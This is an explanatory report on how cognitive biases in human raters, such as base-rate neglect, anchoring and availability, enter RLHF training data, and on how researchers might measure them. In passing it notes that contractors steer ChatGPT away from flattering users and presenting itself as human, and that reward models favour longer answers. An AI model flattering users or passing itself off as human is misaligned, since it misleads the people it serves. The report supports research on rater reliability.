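# Cognitive biases in human feedback and annotation for AI training

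## What do human raters contribute to AI training, and what is a cognitive bias?

Cognitive biases in human feedback are errors of judgement that many people make in the same direction and that enter an AI system through the people who help train it. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text. They then pay people to judge examples and answers, and adjust the models to fit those judgements. In this report, "rater" covers all of these people, whether their job title is annotator, labeller or evaluator. When many raters overrate the same kind of answer, training can push the model towards giving that kind of answer.

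Psychologists have catalogued such errors since the 1970s, largely in experiments unrelated to AI. That work doesn't settle whether paid raters make the same errors on the material they judge. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that the distortions known from psychology "contaminate" the feedback behind commercial AI systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied that literature to judgements of open-ended text, which rather weakens the first claim.

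### Labelling and choosing

Labelling is one of the two main jobs raters do. The rater assigns a category or score to a single item, such as marking a comment as abusive or a scan as showing a tumour. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a freelance journalist who checks AI-generated videos for visual artefacts, surreal errors and inappropriate content, and marks whether they meet a quality standard.

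The other job is to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. The record of that choice is a preference pair. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters are asked to compare because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The method predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. Each task required several hundred to several thousand comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors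 to write sample answers and then rank the model's answers. Raters preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

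### One preference pair, from the screen to the model

Suppose a user writes that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, that a test detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and that they have just tested positive. The user asks how likely they are to be ill. Answer A is warm and confident and puts the chance at 99%, because the test catches 99% of cases. Answer B correctly puts it at about 2%.

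The pair then goes to a rater. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the technology site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Rating scales differ between companies. Some have five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early one at Anthropic had eight points and no tie. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce the rating to a binary signal before training on it, which discards how certain the rater was. The "chosen" answer is the one rated better than the other on the screen, and both may be wrong.

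Suppose our rater picks A. The pair joins a dataset that developers use to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. Answer A was confident and warm, and it repeated the 99% from the question, but the dataset gives the reward model no information about which of these features persuaded the rater.

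In the last stage, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. This is the "reinforcement learning" in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts in this stage, without human labels. A rater's mistake on one pair can therefore affect answers that no rater reads.

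### What companies still use people for in 2026

People no longer supply all of these judgements. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can mark a correct solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. A program can also check whether a response follows an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g". For much of the rest, developers can use another language model to compare responses, a method called AI feedback. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

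The work left to people is mostly what a program cannot check. The contractors in Cox's report work on tone and intent. They steer ChatGPT away from flattering its users and from presenting itself as human, and they follow a guide that calls for answers that are "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. Lambert adds that AI developers also buy prompts for later training and judgements on tasks at the edge of what models can do. The need for those judgements has changed who the raters are. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that the data company Scale AI began with a large number of contractors labelling text and images, and has gradually brought in better-paid ones with doctorates or nursing degrees.

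An OpenAI project can still involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). As the title suggests, some of them had handed the work to a chatbot, so part of what companies record as human judgement is chatbot output.

### The choice formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how a person's choice relates to what that person values. The standard one is:

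P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values the rater places on the two answers, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely the rater's choices follow those values. If the rater values both answers equally, they pick each one half the time. With β = 1, they pick the answer they value more 73% of the time when the values differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as β grows, the probability that the rater picks the answer they value more approaches 1.

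Christiano and colleagues took the formula from a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win. The formula can also be derived from ideas in psychology and economics, as a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences recaps in its *Conclusion*. This derivation assumes that each answer has a fixed value to the rater, that a random disturbance is added to each value at the moment of choice, and that the rater picks the answer with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the difference between them follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula.

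The errors in this model are therefore random. They become rarer as the gap in value between the answers widens, and for any positive β the rater chooses the answer they value more over half the time. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual practice of fixing β at one number treats every departure from the rater's values as uniform noise and none of it as systematic bias. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the choice. But a random answer favours neither side, so this adjustment doesn't account for systematic bias.

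Suppose 75 of 100 raters mistakenly choose answer A in the disease example. With β = 1, the formula fits their choices best when r(A) − r(B) = ln 3, or about 1.1, so the wrong answer gets the higher score. Any other fixed positive β changes the size of the gap but still leaves A ahead. (Horter and colleagues instead lower β for individual comparisons that look biased, so that these count for less.) In the data, a 75–25 split caused by a shared mistake looks the same as one caused by A being the better answer.

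### Heuristics, availability and base rates

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a judgement quickly, without working through all the evidence. A cognitive bias is the pattern of error that results when people use a heuristic where it doesn't fit. People often confuse the two. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), an early experiment on people who judge chatbots, describes biases as simple heuristics that are effective but may lead to worse decisions under uncertainty. The distinction matters because a rater can routinely rely on a heuristic and still be right most of the time.

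The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since common things tend to be easy to recall. It fails when something other than frequency, such as heavy news coverage, makes an example memorable. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying, although the crash barely changed the odds.

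Base-rate neglect is a different error. The base rate is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone examines the particular case, and people who neglect it give it too little weight against the evidence about that case. The disease question shows how much this can matter. Take 100,000 people:

- 100 of them have the disease, and the test detects 99.
- 99,900 do not, and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 4,995 people.

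That makes 5,094 positive results, of which 99 are genuine. 99/5,094 is 1.9%, or about 2%.

The test is still useful, because a positive result raises the chance of illness from 0.1% to about 2%, nearly a twentyfold increase. The chance remains low because so few people had the disease to begin with that false alarms far outnumber real cases. If 1 person in 10 in the tested group had the disease, a positive result would mean a 69% chance of illness. Someone who answers "99%" in both situations has confused the probability of a positive test given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive test, and has ignored the base rate entirely. A person can also neglect the base rate partially, by adjusting for it too little.

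### Noise, disagreement and prejudice

Random errors do far less damage than shared ones. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes ignored the answers and chose at random. Such choices don't consistently favor any kind of answer, so more data can make up for them. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared error lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding raters makes it worse. The same contractor also described picking the worst answer on purpose, which does skew the data in one direction but is sabotage rather than the result of a mental shortcut.

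Disagreement between raters is harder to classify, because they often want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long, and distinguishes such cases from label noise, where a rater has made a mistake. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treats these differences in preference as a problem of fair aggregation, closer to designing a voting system than to quality control.

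One way to tell a bias from a preference is to ask what people would say on reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases. A rater who chose "99%" would presumably change their answer after seeing the arithmetic, while a rater who likes short answers would still like them. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements over values to survive any amount of reflection. They also admit that the test is imperfect, since people's biases can't be neatly separated from a perfectly rational self underneath. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), narrows the problem by assuming that each output has a quality someone could in theory establish. This makes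 systematic error much easier to define but leaves out contested values.

Social prejudice, such as marking an answer down for the dialect it is written in, is also systematic when many raters share it. It involves attitudes towards groups of people, but a cognitive bias need not, since someone can neglect base rates for diseases or faulty aircraft parts without any such attitude. Horter and colleagues removed the stereotyping questions from their test data for this reason, and Irving and Askell list "ethical biases such as in-group bias" alongside the cognitive ones. The two categories overlap somewhat, as vivid news stories about one group can feed a stereotype through availability bias.

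### Where the question came from, and how much of it is conjecture

Irving and Askell's paper also framed this question for AI safety research. They argued that if developers train AI on people's answers about what they want, the quality of those answers is an empirical matter that most machine-learning researchers are not trained to investigate. They expected direct answers to reflect mainly fast, heuristic thinking. They asked social scientists to run experiments in which people played the part of the AI systems, so that the work would not have to wait for better models. Much of the paper is about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The paper reports no measurements of raters. AISI's agenda builds directly on it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still described the psychology of these judgements as "strikingly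 under-examined" in 2026.

Google DeepMind's safety plan is more specific about which biases to expect. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list six that "could influence" raters:

- primacy and recency effects (extra weight on whatever comes first or last)
- egocentric bias (leaning on one's own point of view)
- self-enhancement bias (seeing oneself in a flattering light)
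- acquiescence bias (a tendency to agree)
- risk aversion
- myopia (too much weight on the near term)

This is a hypothesis. The studies Shah and colleagues cite for these biases come from general psychology, and it is a reasonable inference that the same biases affect people comparing chatbot answers. In their best-documented example, reward models favour longer answers, but they don't claim to know why. Raters may simply like length, or fall back on "longer is better" when they are tired or can't evaluate the content. Or they may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the reward model has learned to favour length instead. Shah and colleagues don't list availability or base-rate neglect, but they say their list isn't exhaustive.

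## How can psychology tasks be adapted to measure a rater's biases?

An ordinary preference pair can't show whether a rater was biased, because it often has no agreed right answer and the rater may just have liked the one they picked. Psychologists avoid this by using problems with one correct answer and one predictable wrong answer. Researchers can use these problems with raters in two ways. They can give raters a reasoning test and check whether the results correlate with how the same people rate AI answers. Or they can include the problems in the rating work and see which answers people choose.

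### A reasoning test, then ratings

Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten university graduates a separate 20-item rationality test and grouped them by score. Each person then judged whether 25 GPT-4 answers to new multiple-choice rationality questions were correct, and judged the same answers again in a second round. A psychology PhD student supplied the "expert" labels.

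| Average per group | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements unchanged in the second round | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Share of judgements that differed from the expert's | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Alsagheer and colleagues conclude that developers should screen raters before hiring them, audit their consistency and give reliable raters more weight. That may be good advice, but their experiment only weakly supports it.

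Ten people is a very small sample, and the paper doesn't give the size of each group. If there were five in each, one careless person would account for a fifth of the group's average. The paper reports p < 0.01 without naming the statistical test. It also calls the groups "legal experts" and "general population" at one point, although people were supposedly grouped by test score. If the high scorers were lawyers, their training or their care with documents could explain the gap as well as rationality does.

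The low scorers' consistency is also odd. At 0.45, it is slightly below the 0.5 expected from flipping a coin in both rounds, yet this group agreed with the expert 66% of the time. If they were equally accurate in both rounds and their errors in the two rounds were unrelated, they should have repeated at least 55% of their judgements on average (0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55). A couple of erratic people could cause this mismatch in such a small group.

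Relying on one expert is another weakness, because any mistake in the student's labels counts against the raters who got the answer right. A second expert working independently would at least have shown how often two qualified people disagree.

Even with a thousand participants, the deviation score would not measure the kind of bias that matters for training, because it counts disagreements with the expert without recording their direction. A rater who errs at random on a third of the answers gets the same score as one who errs on a third because of the same bias. The rated material was also more of the same kind of puzzle. People who are good at rationality questions would be expected to be good at checking answers to them, so the result is weak evidence of how they would rate a chatbot's medical advice.

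### The problem inside the rating

The other design places the task within raters' normal work instead of giving them a separate test. For example, partway through a normal day, raters might see two answers to the disease-test question, where the true chance of illness after a positive result is about 2%. One answer says "very likely" and the other says "about 2%", and raters choose the better one.

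A rater who picks "very likely" has given the answer we would expect from someone who neglects the base rate, but they may have had other reasons. They may prefer plain words to percentages, or they may have assumed that the user took the test because of symptoms. In that case, the chance of illness was well above 1 in 1,000 before the test, and a high answer is reasonable. The choice of "about 2%" is no easier to interpret, because the rater may have done the arithmetic, recognised a famous puzzle, or just trusted the answer with a number in it.

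Two wording changes deal with some of this. The prompt can state that the user had no symptoms and took the test during routine screening, and both answers can give a percentage.

In a second version of the question, 1 person in 10 has the disease instead of 1 in 1,000, which raises the correct answer to about 69%. Researchers can then offer the same two answers, "about 2%" and "about 69%", under both versions and change only the base rate in the prompt, so that each answer is right in one version and wrong in the other.

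| Choice when 1 in 1,000 are ill | Choice when 1 in 10 are ill | What the pattern fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | The rater used the base rate, at least roughly |
| 69% | 69% | The rater neglected the base rate, or likes high or cautious figures |
| 2% | 2% | The rater likes reassuring figures, or has learned that the low number is the "trick" answer |
| 69% | 2% | The rater misread the question or guessed |

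One rater's pattern is weak evidence, because someone who guesses both times has a one-in-four chance of landing in any given row. Across many raters, the second, third and fourth rows would be about equally common if guessing were the only source of error. A large surplus in the second row therefore points to neglect or a preference for high figures, though the table can't show which.

### Controls

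Length and tone are the first things to match between the two answers, because a rater can choose a longer or warmer answer without having any view on the probability. The safest method is to write one answer and change only the figure. The other sentences then have to suit both figures, so a phrase like "Try not to worry", which reads naturally with 2% but badly with 69%, has to be cut.

Half of the raters should see the correct answer on the left and half on the right. Someone who always clicks on the left then makes as many right choices as wrong ones, which adds noise but doesn't push the total either way. (Swapping the answers for the same rater is a test of consistency in its own right.)

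Raters also make careless mistakes, and researchers can measure how often by mixing in gold-standard items with no trap in them, such as a user who asks for 5% of 200 and gets the answers 10 and 40. If raters choose wrongly on 8% of these, then an error rate of about 8% on the disease question could be carelessness rather than bias. The trap items should be rare and varied, because a rater who sees three questions about disease screening in one morning will start treating the work as an exam.

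Separating taste from error requires another experimental condition. Researchers could show a random half of the raters the worked arithmetic before they choose, using counts of people instead of percentages. This is a small-scale version of Irving and Askell's reflection test. If the wrong choices mostly disappear among raters who saw the arithmetic, they were errors. If they persist, the raters may want something other than accuracy, such as an answer that gets the user to see a doctor.

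The drawback is that raters can easily guess from the arithmetic which answer the researchers want. A subtler option is to ask every rater which answer they would rather receive, and then which one is more accurate. A rater who prefers 69% but marks 2% as more accurate likes the higher figure despite understanding base rates. The preference question comes first because asking about accuracy first could prompt a calculation that the rater would otherwise have skipped.

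Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. Some choices may therefore be neither taste nor error. They argue that developers should establish whether a response is a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. This is a small worry for the disease pair, which has a correct answer, but a large one for pairs about tone or values, where no gold-standard item can show whether a response is a preference.

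### How many comparisons does it take?

Some biases have no wrong answer to count. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, one opens with a vivid story, and the question is whether raters lean towards the story. Unbiased raters should pick it 50% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, the number of independent comparisons needed to detect the lean is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

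The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real lean, at 80%. With 780 comparisons, the observed share typically differs from the true share by about 1.8 percentage points, so researchers would treat anything above roughly 53.5% as a real lean. If the true share is 55%, the observed share will exceed that threshold four times in five.

Halving the gap between the two shares roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so small biases take far more data to detect. About 194 comparisons are enough to detect a 60% share and about 29 to detect 75%, but 52.5% takes more than 3,100. Comparing two conditions takes even more data. To tell a 55% share among raters who saw the arithmetic from a 50% share among those who didn't, researchers need about 1,565 comparisons in each condition.

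All of these figures assume independent comparisons, which in practice means one per rater. Studies usually collect several from each rater, because finding and training a rater costs far more than collecting another comparison. When each rater makes m comparisons, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. With 20 comparisons per rater and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the required 780 comparisons become about 2,260, made by 113 raters. By the same formula, the 250 first-round judgements that Alsagheer and colleagues collected would provide about as much information as 74 independent ones.

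Different raters' judgements can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may shift raters' judgements together, which would further reduce the effective sample size. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing. If a whole team is tired at the end of the same shift, hiring more people for that shift won't help, and researchers would do better to spread the comparisons over several days and sites.

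For the disease pair, the useful baseline is the error rate on a problem of similar difficulty that has no base-rate trap, not 50%. Informed, careful raters should rarely choose the wrong answer, so even a 30% error rate can indicate a serious bias.

### Ready-made questions

Writing good items takes time, but two large sets already exist. Both were built to test language models, so neither includes results from raters.

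BRU (short for Balance Rigor and Utility) is the smaller set. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, describe 205 multiple-choice questions, which a psychologist developed with advice from a medical data expert. They cover eight biases:

| Bias | Questions | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | 40 | Giving too little weight to how common something is |
| Regression fallacy | 35 | Finding a cause for what is only a return to the average |
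| Insensitivity to sample size | 30 | Forgetting that small samples vary more |
| Overconfidence | 30 | Trusting one's own knowledge or skill too much |
| Anchoring | 20 | Staying too close to a number or price seen earlier |
| Gambler's fallacy | 20 | Expecting luck to even out after a losing run |
| Conjunction fallacy | 15 | Rating a narrow description as likelier than a broader one that includes it |
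| Sunk cost | 15 | Carrying on because of money already spent |

The list doesn't include availability, although one of the conjunction questions comes close to testing it. Its options are eight-letter words whose sixth letter is "e" and eight-letter words ending in "-ness". Every word in the second group also belongs to the first, so the first must be at least as common. But words ending in "-ness" are much easier to think of.

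Some answers in the key are open to dispute. In one base-rate question, 35% of a technology company's employees are engineers and 65% are salespeople. An employee has won the company's technology innovation competition, and the question is which department they probably come from. The official answer, sales, is right only if an engineer is less than 1.86 times (65/35) as likely to win as a salesperson, and engineers could easily have a bigger advantage.

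GPT-4 chose engineering, gave that reason, and was marked wrong. It got only 17.5% of the base-rate questions right when it had to pick an option, and answer keys like this one may partly explain the low score. Anyone who uses BRU on raters should first remove the questions whose answer keys a competent statistician would dispute.

The other set, which Horter and colleagues call CogBias, is far larger. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generated 30,000 test cases, with five variations for each pairing of 30 biases with 200 management scenarios. Each case has a control version and a treatment version that differ only in the part meant to trigger the bias. In one anchoring case, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The treatment version first raises the question of whether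 to spend more than 87%. The shift between the two answers gives a bias score from −1 to 1. GPT-4o filled in the scenario details. The researchers checked 300 cases by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the test.

CogBias covers availability. It doesn't cover base-rate neglect, but it tests for conservatism, the tendency to revise a belief too little when new evidence comes in. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) describes a third collection, with 220 scenario templates for biases including availability and representativeness (judging by how well a case fits a stereotype).

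These cases are harder to use with people than with models because people remember what they have seen. Malberg and colleagues gave a model the control and treatment versions in two separate calls, so the first answer couldn't affect the second. A person who has just seen one version will recognise the other. Researchers can give each version to different people, but this measures the group's average bias, not any one rater's. Or they can show the same rater both versions a few weeks apart and hope the rater has forgotten the first.

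The multiple-choice questions also have to be turned into preference pairs. Horter and colleagues have already done this for both sets, giving each pair a correct answer and a biased one. For BRU, they kept the official answer and had a language model choose the option that best fitted the bias. For CogBias, they took the options with the lowest and highest bias scores. They then simulated the raters' choices to train a model. Their paper doesn't include an experiment on people, but the pairs are ready for one.

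### Does a puzzle score predict how someone rates?

A reasoning test is useful for screening raters only if people who do badly on it also do badly at rating. They probably won't always, because the same person can make opposite mistakes on the same numbers.

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave online participants the same problem in two forms. In the first, a computer picks urn A with a 25% chance or urn B with a 75% chance, then draws a ball from it. In urn A 80% of the balls are green, and in urn B 20% are. Participants were told that the ball is green and asked how likely it is to have come from urn A. In the second form, 25% of a city's taxis are green and 75% are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that a green taxi caused an accident. Participants were asked how likely it is that the taxi was green. The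 correct answer to both is 57%, and participants earned a bonus for answering within five percentage points of it.

Few did. With the urns, many people answered 25%, the base rate, and others answered 80% or 50%. With the taxis, many more answered 80%, the accuracy of the witness, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people solved both problems, much of the change came from individuals who went with the base rate for the urns and ignored it for the taxis. On a screening test made of urn problems, these people would appear to rely too much on base rates, but they would neglect the base rate in a story about a real patient.

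Smaller changes of wording also affected people's answers. Naming the urns after their main colour, and describing how often a ball "matched" its urn, raised the share who answered 80% from 15.5% to 22.8%. Calling the witness "very unreliable", with the 80% figure unchanged, moved people back towards the base rate. Bordalo and colleagues argue that attention explains all these results, because people notice whichever feature the wording makes prominent, use the number attached to it and forget the rest.

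This makes it hard to justify a single bias score per rater, but testing can still be useful. Participants who made a particular mistake on one problem were more likely to make it again on a similar one. A test should therefore predict rating behaviour better the more it resembles the rating work, which favours problems hidden in real preference pairs over a separate set of puzzles. Researchers also need to present the same problem in several wordings and settings, because a single disease question would measure the effect of its particular wording.

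The clusters also matter when choosing which wrong answer to pair with the correct one. The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, close to the correct 57%, but hardly anyone gave an answer near that average. In the disease question, the corresponding clusters would be at 0.1%, 50% and 99%. A rater who believes the answer is 0.1% will pick "about 2%" over "about 99%" and appear to have reasoned correctly. To catch that mistake, some pairs have to offer 2% and 0.1%.

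Researchers could find out whether test scores predict ratings with a fairly small study. They would give raters the test, record their choices on ordinary work that experts had checked, and correlate the two. Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 raters. With ten raters, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be statistically significant.

### Asking for a distribution

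Preference pairs and puzzles are both limited because they collect only one choice or one number. If a rater gives too low a probability after seeing strong evidence, researchers can't tell from that number alone whether the rater gave the base rate too much weight, gave the evidence too little, or started from their own base rate because they didn't believe the one in the question.

In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) found a way to separate the two biases. They told participants that a bag held red and blue chips and asked how likely each possible percentage of red chips was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Participants answered by drawing a histogram with 11 sliders. They then saw four red chips and one blue one and drew the histogram again.

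Researchers need to know the shape of a person's initial beliefs as well as the average. Two people might both expect a third of the chips to be red, but the first thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, while the second thinks it is a mixture. After seeing a single red chip, the first should raise their estimate to about 0.7 and the second only to about 0.43. Both would be reasoning correctly, but a researcher who had asked only for their starting estimates would conclude that one of them was overreacting.

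Howe and colleagues used the two histograms to estimate two weights for each person. The first is the weight on the starting belief, where 0 means the person ignored it and 1 means they used it fully. The second is the weight on the evidence, where a value below 1 means they treated five chips as if there were fewer. In the first experiment, 51% of people had a weight below 0.1 on their own stated starting belief, and about half gave the evidence too little weight. The two weights were almost unrelated, so people who neglected base rates were about as likely as others to underuse evidence.

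Participants were less likely to ignore the base rate when it was stated for them. In the third experiment, some participants had to supply their own starting belief, and others were given one that was about the same on average. In the first group, 44% ignored it almost entirely, compared with 26% in the second. Real prompts to a chatbot seldom include a base rate, but the disease question does, so it may overstate how well raters use base rates on everyday material.

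Sliders are too slow for routine rating work, and they deter some people. Howe and colleagues excluded between 13% and 20% of participants in each experiment for failing a check against bots or leaving the sliders untouched. The method is better suited to a small group of raters, whose histograms could supplement a larger set of preference pairs. These raters could draw one histogram after reading the user's question and another after reading the AI's answer, which would show whether a rater who chose "69%" had ignored the base rate or had never believed it.

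## Do availability and anchoring affect the labels people produce?

Anchoring, the pull of the first value or answer a person sees, seems to affect labels, at least when that answer is a suggestion on the rater's screen. The case for availability is weaker because, although researchers have found working habits that the availability heuristic could produce, rushing could produce most of them too.

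### Habits in people who write training data

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for these habits in 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers read opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote a four-option multiple-choice question about each. The instructions asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer without reading both the question and the passage. The workers wrote 1,225 questions, while the researchers logged the workers' keystrokes and how long they took.

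Malaviya and colleagues couldn't tell from a finished question how its writer was thinking, so they counted features that a heuristic might produce and averaged them for each worker, calling these averages traces. Two traces were meant to capture availability. One was how often the correct answer was the first option, on the theory that writers already have the answer in mind and type it before inventing the wrong ones. The other was how often the correct answer appeared in the first or last sentence of the passage, because people remember the beginning and end of a series best. The remaining traces measured time, effort, copying from the passage and repetitive phrasing.

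To check whether the traces were related to intuitive thinking, the researchers gave 49 of the workers versions of the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. The lamp costs $25, but the tempting answer is $50. Test scores correlated moderately with the traces, and most strongly with a single number that combined them all.

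Workers with strong traces also wrote worse questions. More of their questions were invalid, and more could be answered by matching words in the question to words in the passage. Malaviya and colleagues then tested the questions on models with some or all of the passage withheld. A model given no passage got 42% of all the questions right, against 25% for guessing, and one given only the first and last sentences got 56%. These models did better on questions from the workers with the strongest traces. For the first-or-last-sentence trace, this is partly circular, since a model given only those sentences will do well when one of them contains the answer. Except for that trace, the pattern also held in 1,982 questions from another project, which used passages from many sources. The first-or-last-sentence trace may therefore reflect how Wikipedia articles are written more than it reflects memory.

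In the last step, the researchers trained one model on questions written by the one-third of workers with the strongest trace, and another on the same number of questions written by randomly chosen workers. They tested each model on the remaining questions.

| Trace | Accuracy (%), strongest third | Accuracy (%), random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is the first option | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Correct answer is in the first or last sentence | 84.8 | 88.1 |
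| Little time spent | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Little effort | 85.1 | 88.6 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Repetitive wording | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| All traces combined | 83.4 | 86.9 |

Most of the gaps are about three points, but the gap for the first-option trace is only 0.6, less than the spread between repeated runs with random workers. The comparison is also flawed because the test questions changed along with the training questions. A model trained on the strongest third was tested on questions from everyone else, which the earlier results suggest were harder. Some of the drop could therefore come from harder test questions rather than worse training. Testing both models on the same questions would show whether it does.

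### Availability or haste?

Malaviya and colleagues rightly don't claim to have shown that any worker used a particular heuristic. Availability is a way of judging how common or likely something is, and these workers weren't judging either. They may type the correct answer first just because it's convenient. A worker who reads only the first sentence will write a question about it, regardless of how easily they remember things.

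The traces tend to occur in the same workers, which also points towards low effort. The researchers picked out the top quarter of workers on each of six traces. If the traces were unrelated, about 4% of workers would be in the top quarter on four or more, but 14% were. A shared cause such as low effort would explain this, although some of the traces overlap anyway, since someone who types little will tend to finish sooner. Tiredness is a less likely cause, because the traces didn't increase as workers completed more questions.

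An experiment could test whether workers write about the first sentence of a passage because they remember it better or because they skip the rest. Researchers could shuffle the sentences of each passage to change which ones workers remember, then ask a quick question about the middle before the writing starts to check that workers read everything. If workers who answer correctly still write about whichever sentence came first, memory becomes a better explanation than skipping.

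*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) uses "availability bias" in yet another sense, to mean that annotators are more likely to assign a label they have used recently. This is closer to the original idea, because a recently used label comes to mind easily. But the guide presents this as advice based on its writers' experience of running a large labelling project, and does not measure the effect.

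A little data fits their description. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. All three tended to give the same label in longer and longer runs as the batches went by, while their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. The longer runs could reflect availability, haste again, or neither. If labels are independent and one label makes up a share p of them, its average run is 1/(1 − p) labels long. A label that rises from 50% to 60% of the tweets will therefore go from average runs of 2 to 2.5 without any bias. Comparing the real sequence with shuffled copies of the same labels would rule that out.

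### A checklist for task designers

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) presents 12 questions for designers of labelling tasks to go through before collecting data. The list is adapted from one that psychologists wrote for business decisions. The paper's running example is a task in which workers mark whether a product is relevant to the search "paella pan".

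The anchoring item concerns the risk that workers rely too heavily on a reference point. For example, workers may call an ordinary saucepan relevant if it follows a few products that have nothing to do with kitchens, though they would have rejected it after a row of real paella pans. The availability item concerns the risk that Spanish products will seem relevant because paella readily brings Spain to mind. Here "availability" refers to stereotyped associations, a third meaning of the word. The salience item covers products that stand out for an irrelevant reason, such as a title in capitals. Groupthink is a risk if workers can see that most others marked the product as relevant, and overconfidence is a risk if they can't tell a paella pan from a wok and don't know it.

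These are all ways the task could go wrong. Draws and colleagues illustrated the list with the paella task but collected their data on a different one. In that task, 109 workers read search results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist, and rated the viewpoint of each result. The researchers tested for anchoring by comparing each worker's first rating with the average of that worker's later ratings, and found a correlation of 0.31.

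That is weak evidence of anchoring. A worker who reads everything as supportive will give high ratings throughout, even if the first rating has no influence on the later ones. A topic whose search results mostly lean one way can produce the same pattern. A better test would randomize which result came first and compare the later ratings.

The researchers then dropped the ambiguous search results, hired workers with better track records and ran the task again on nine topics. The correlation fell to 0.04, and agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Since they changed the material and the workers together, it isn't clear which change helped. The second round also had only 56 workers, so it had about a one-in-three chance of missing a correlation of 0.31.

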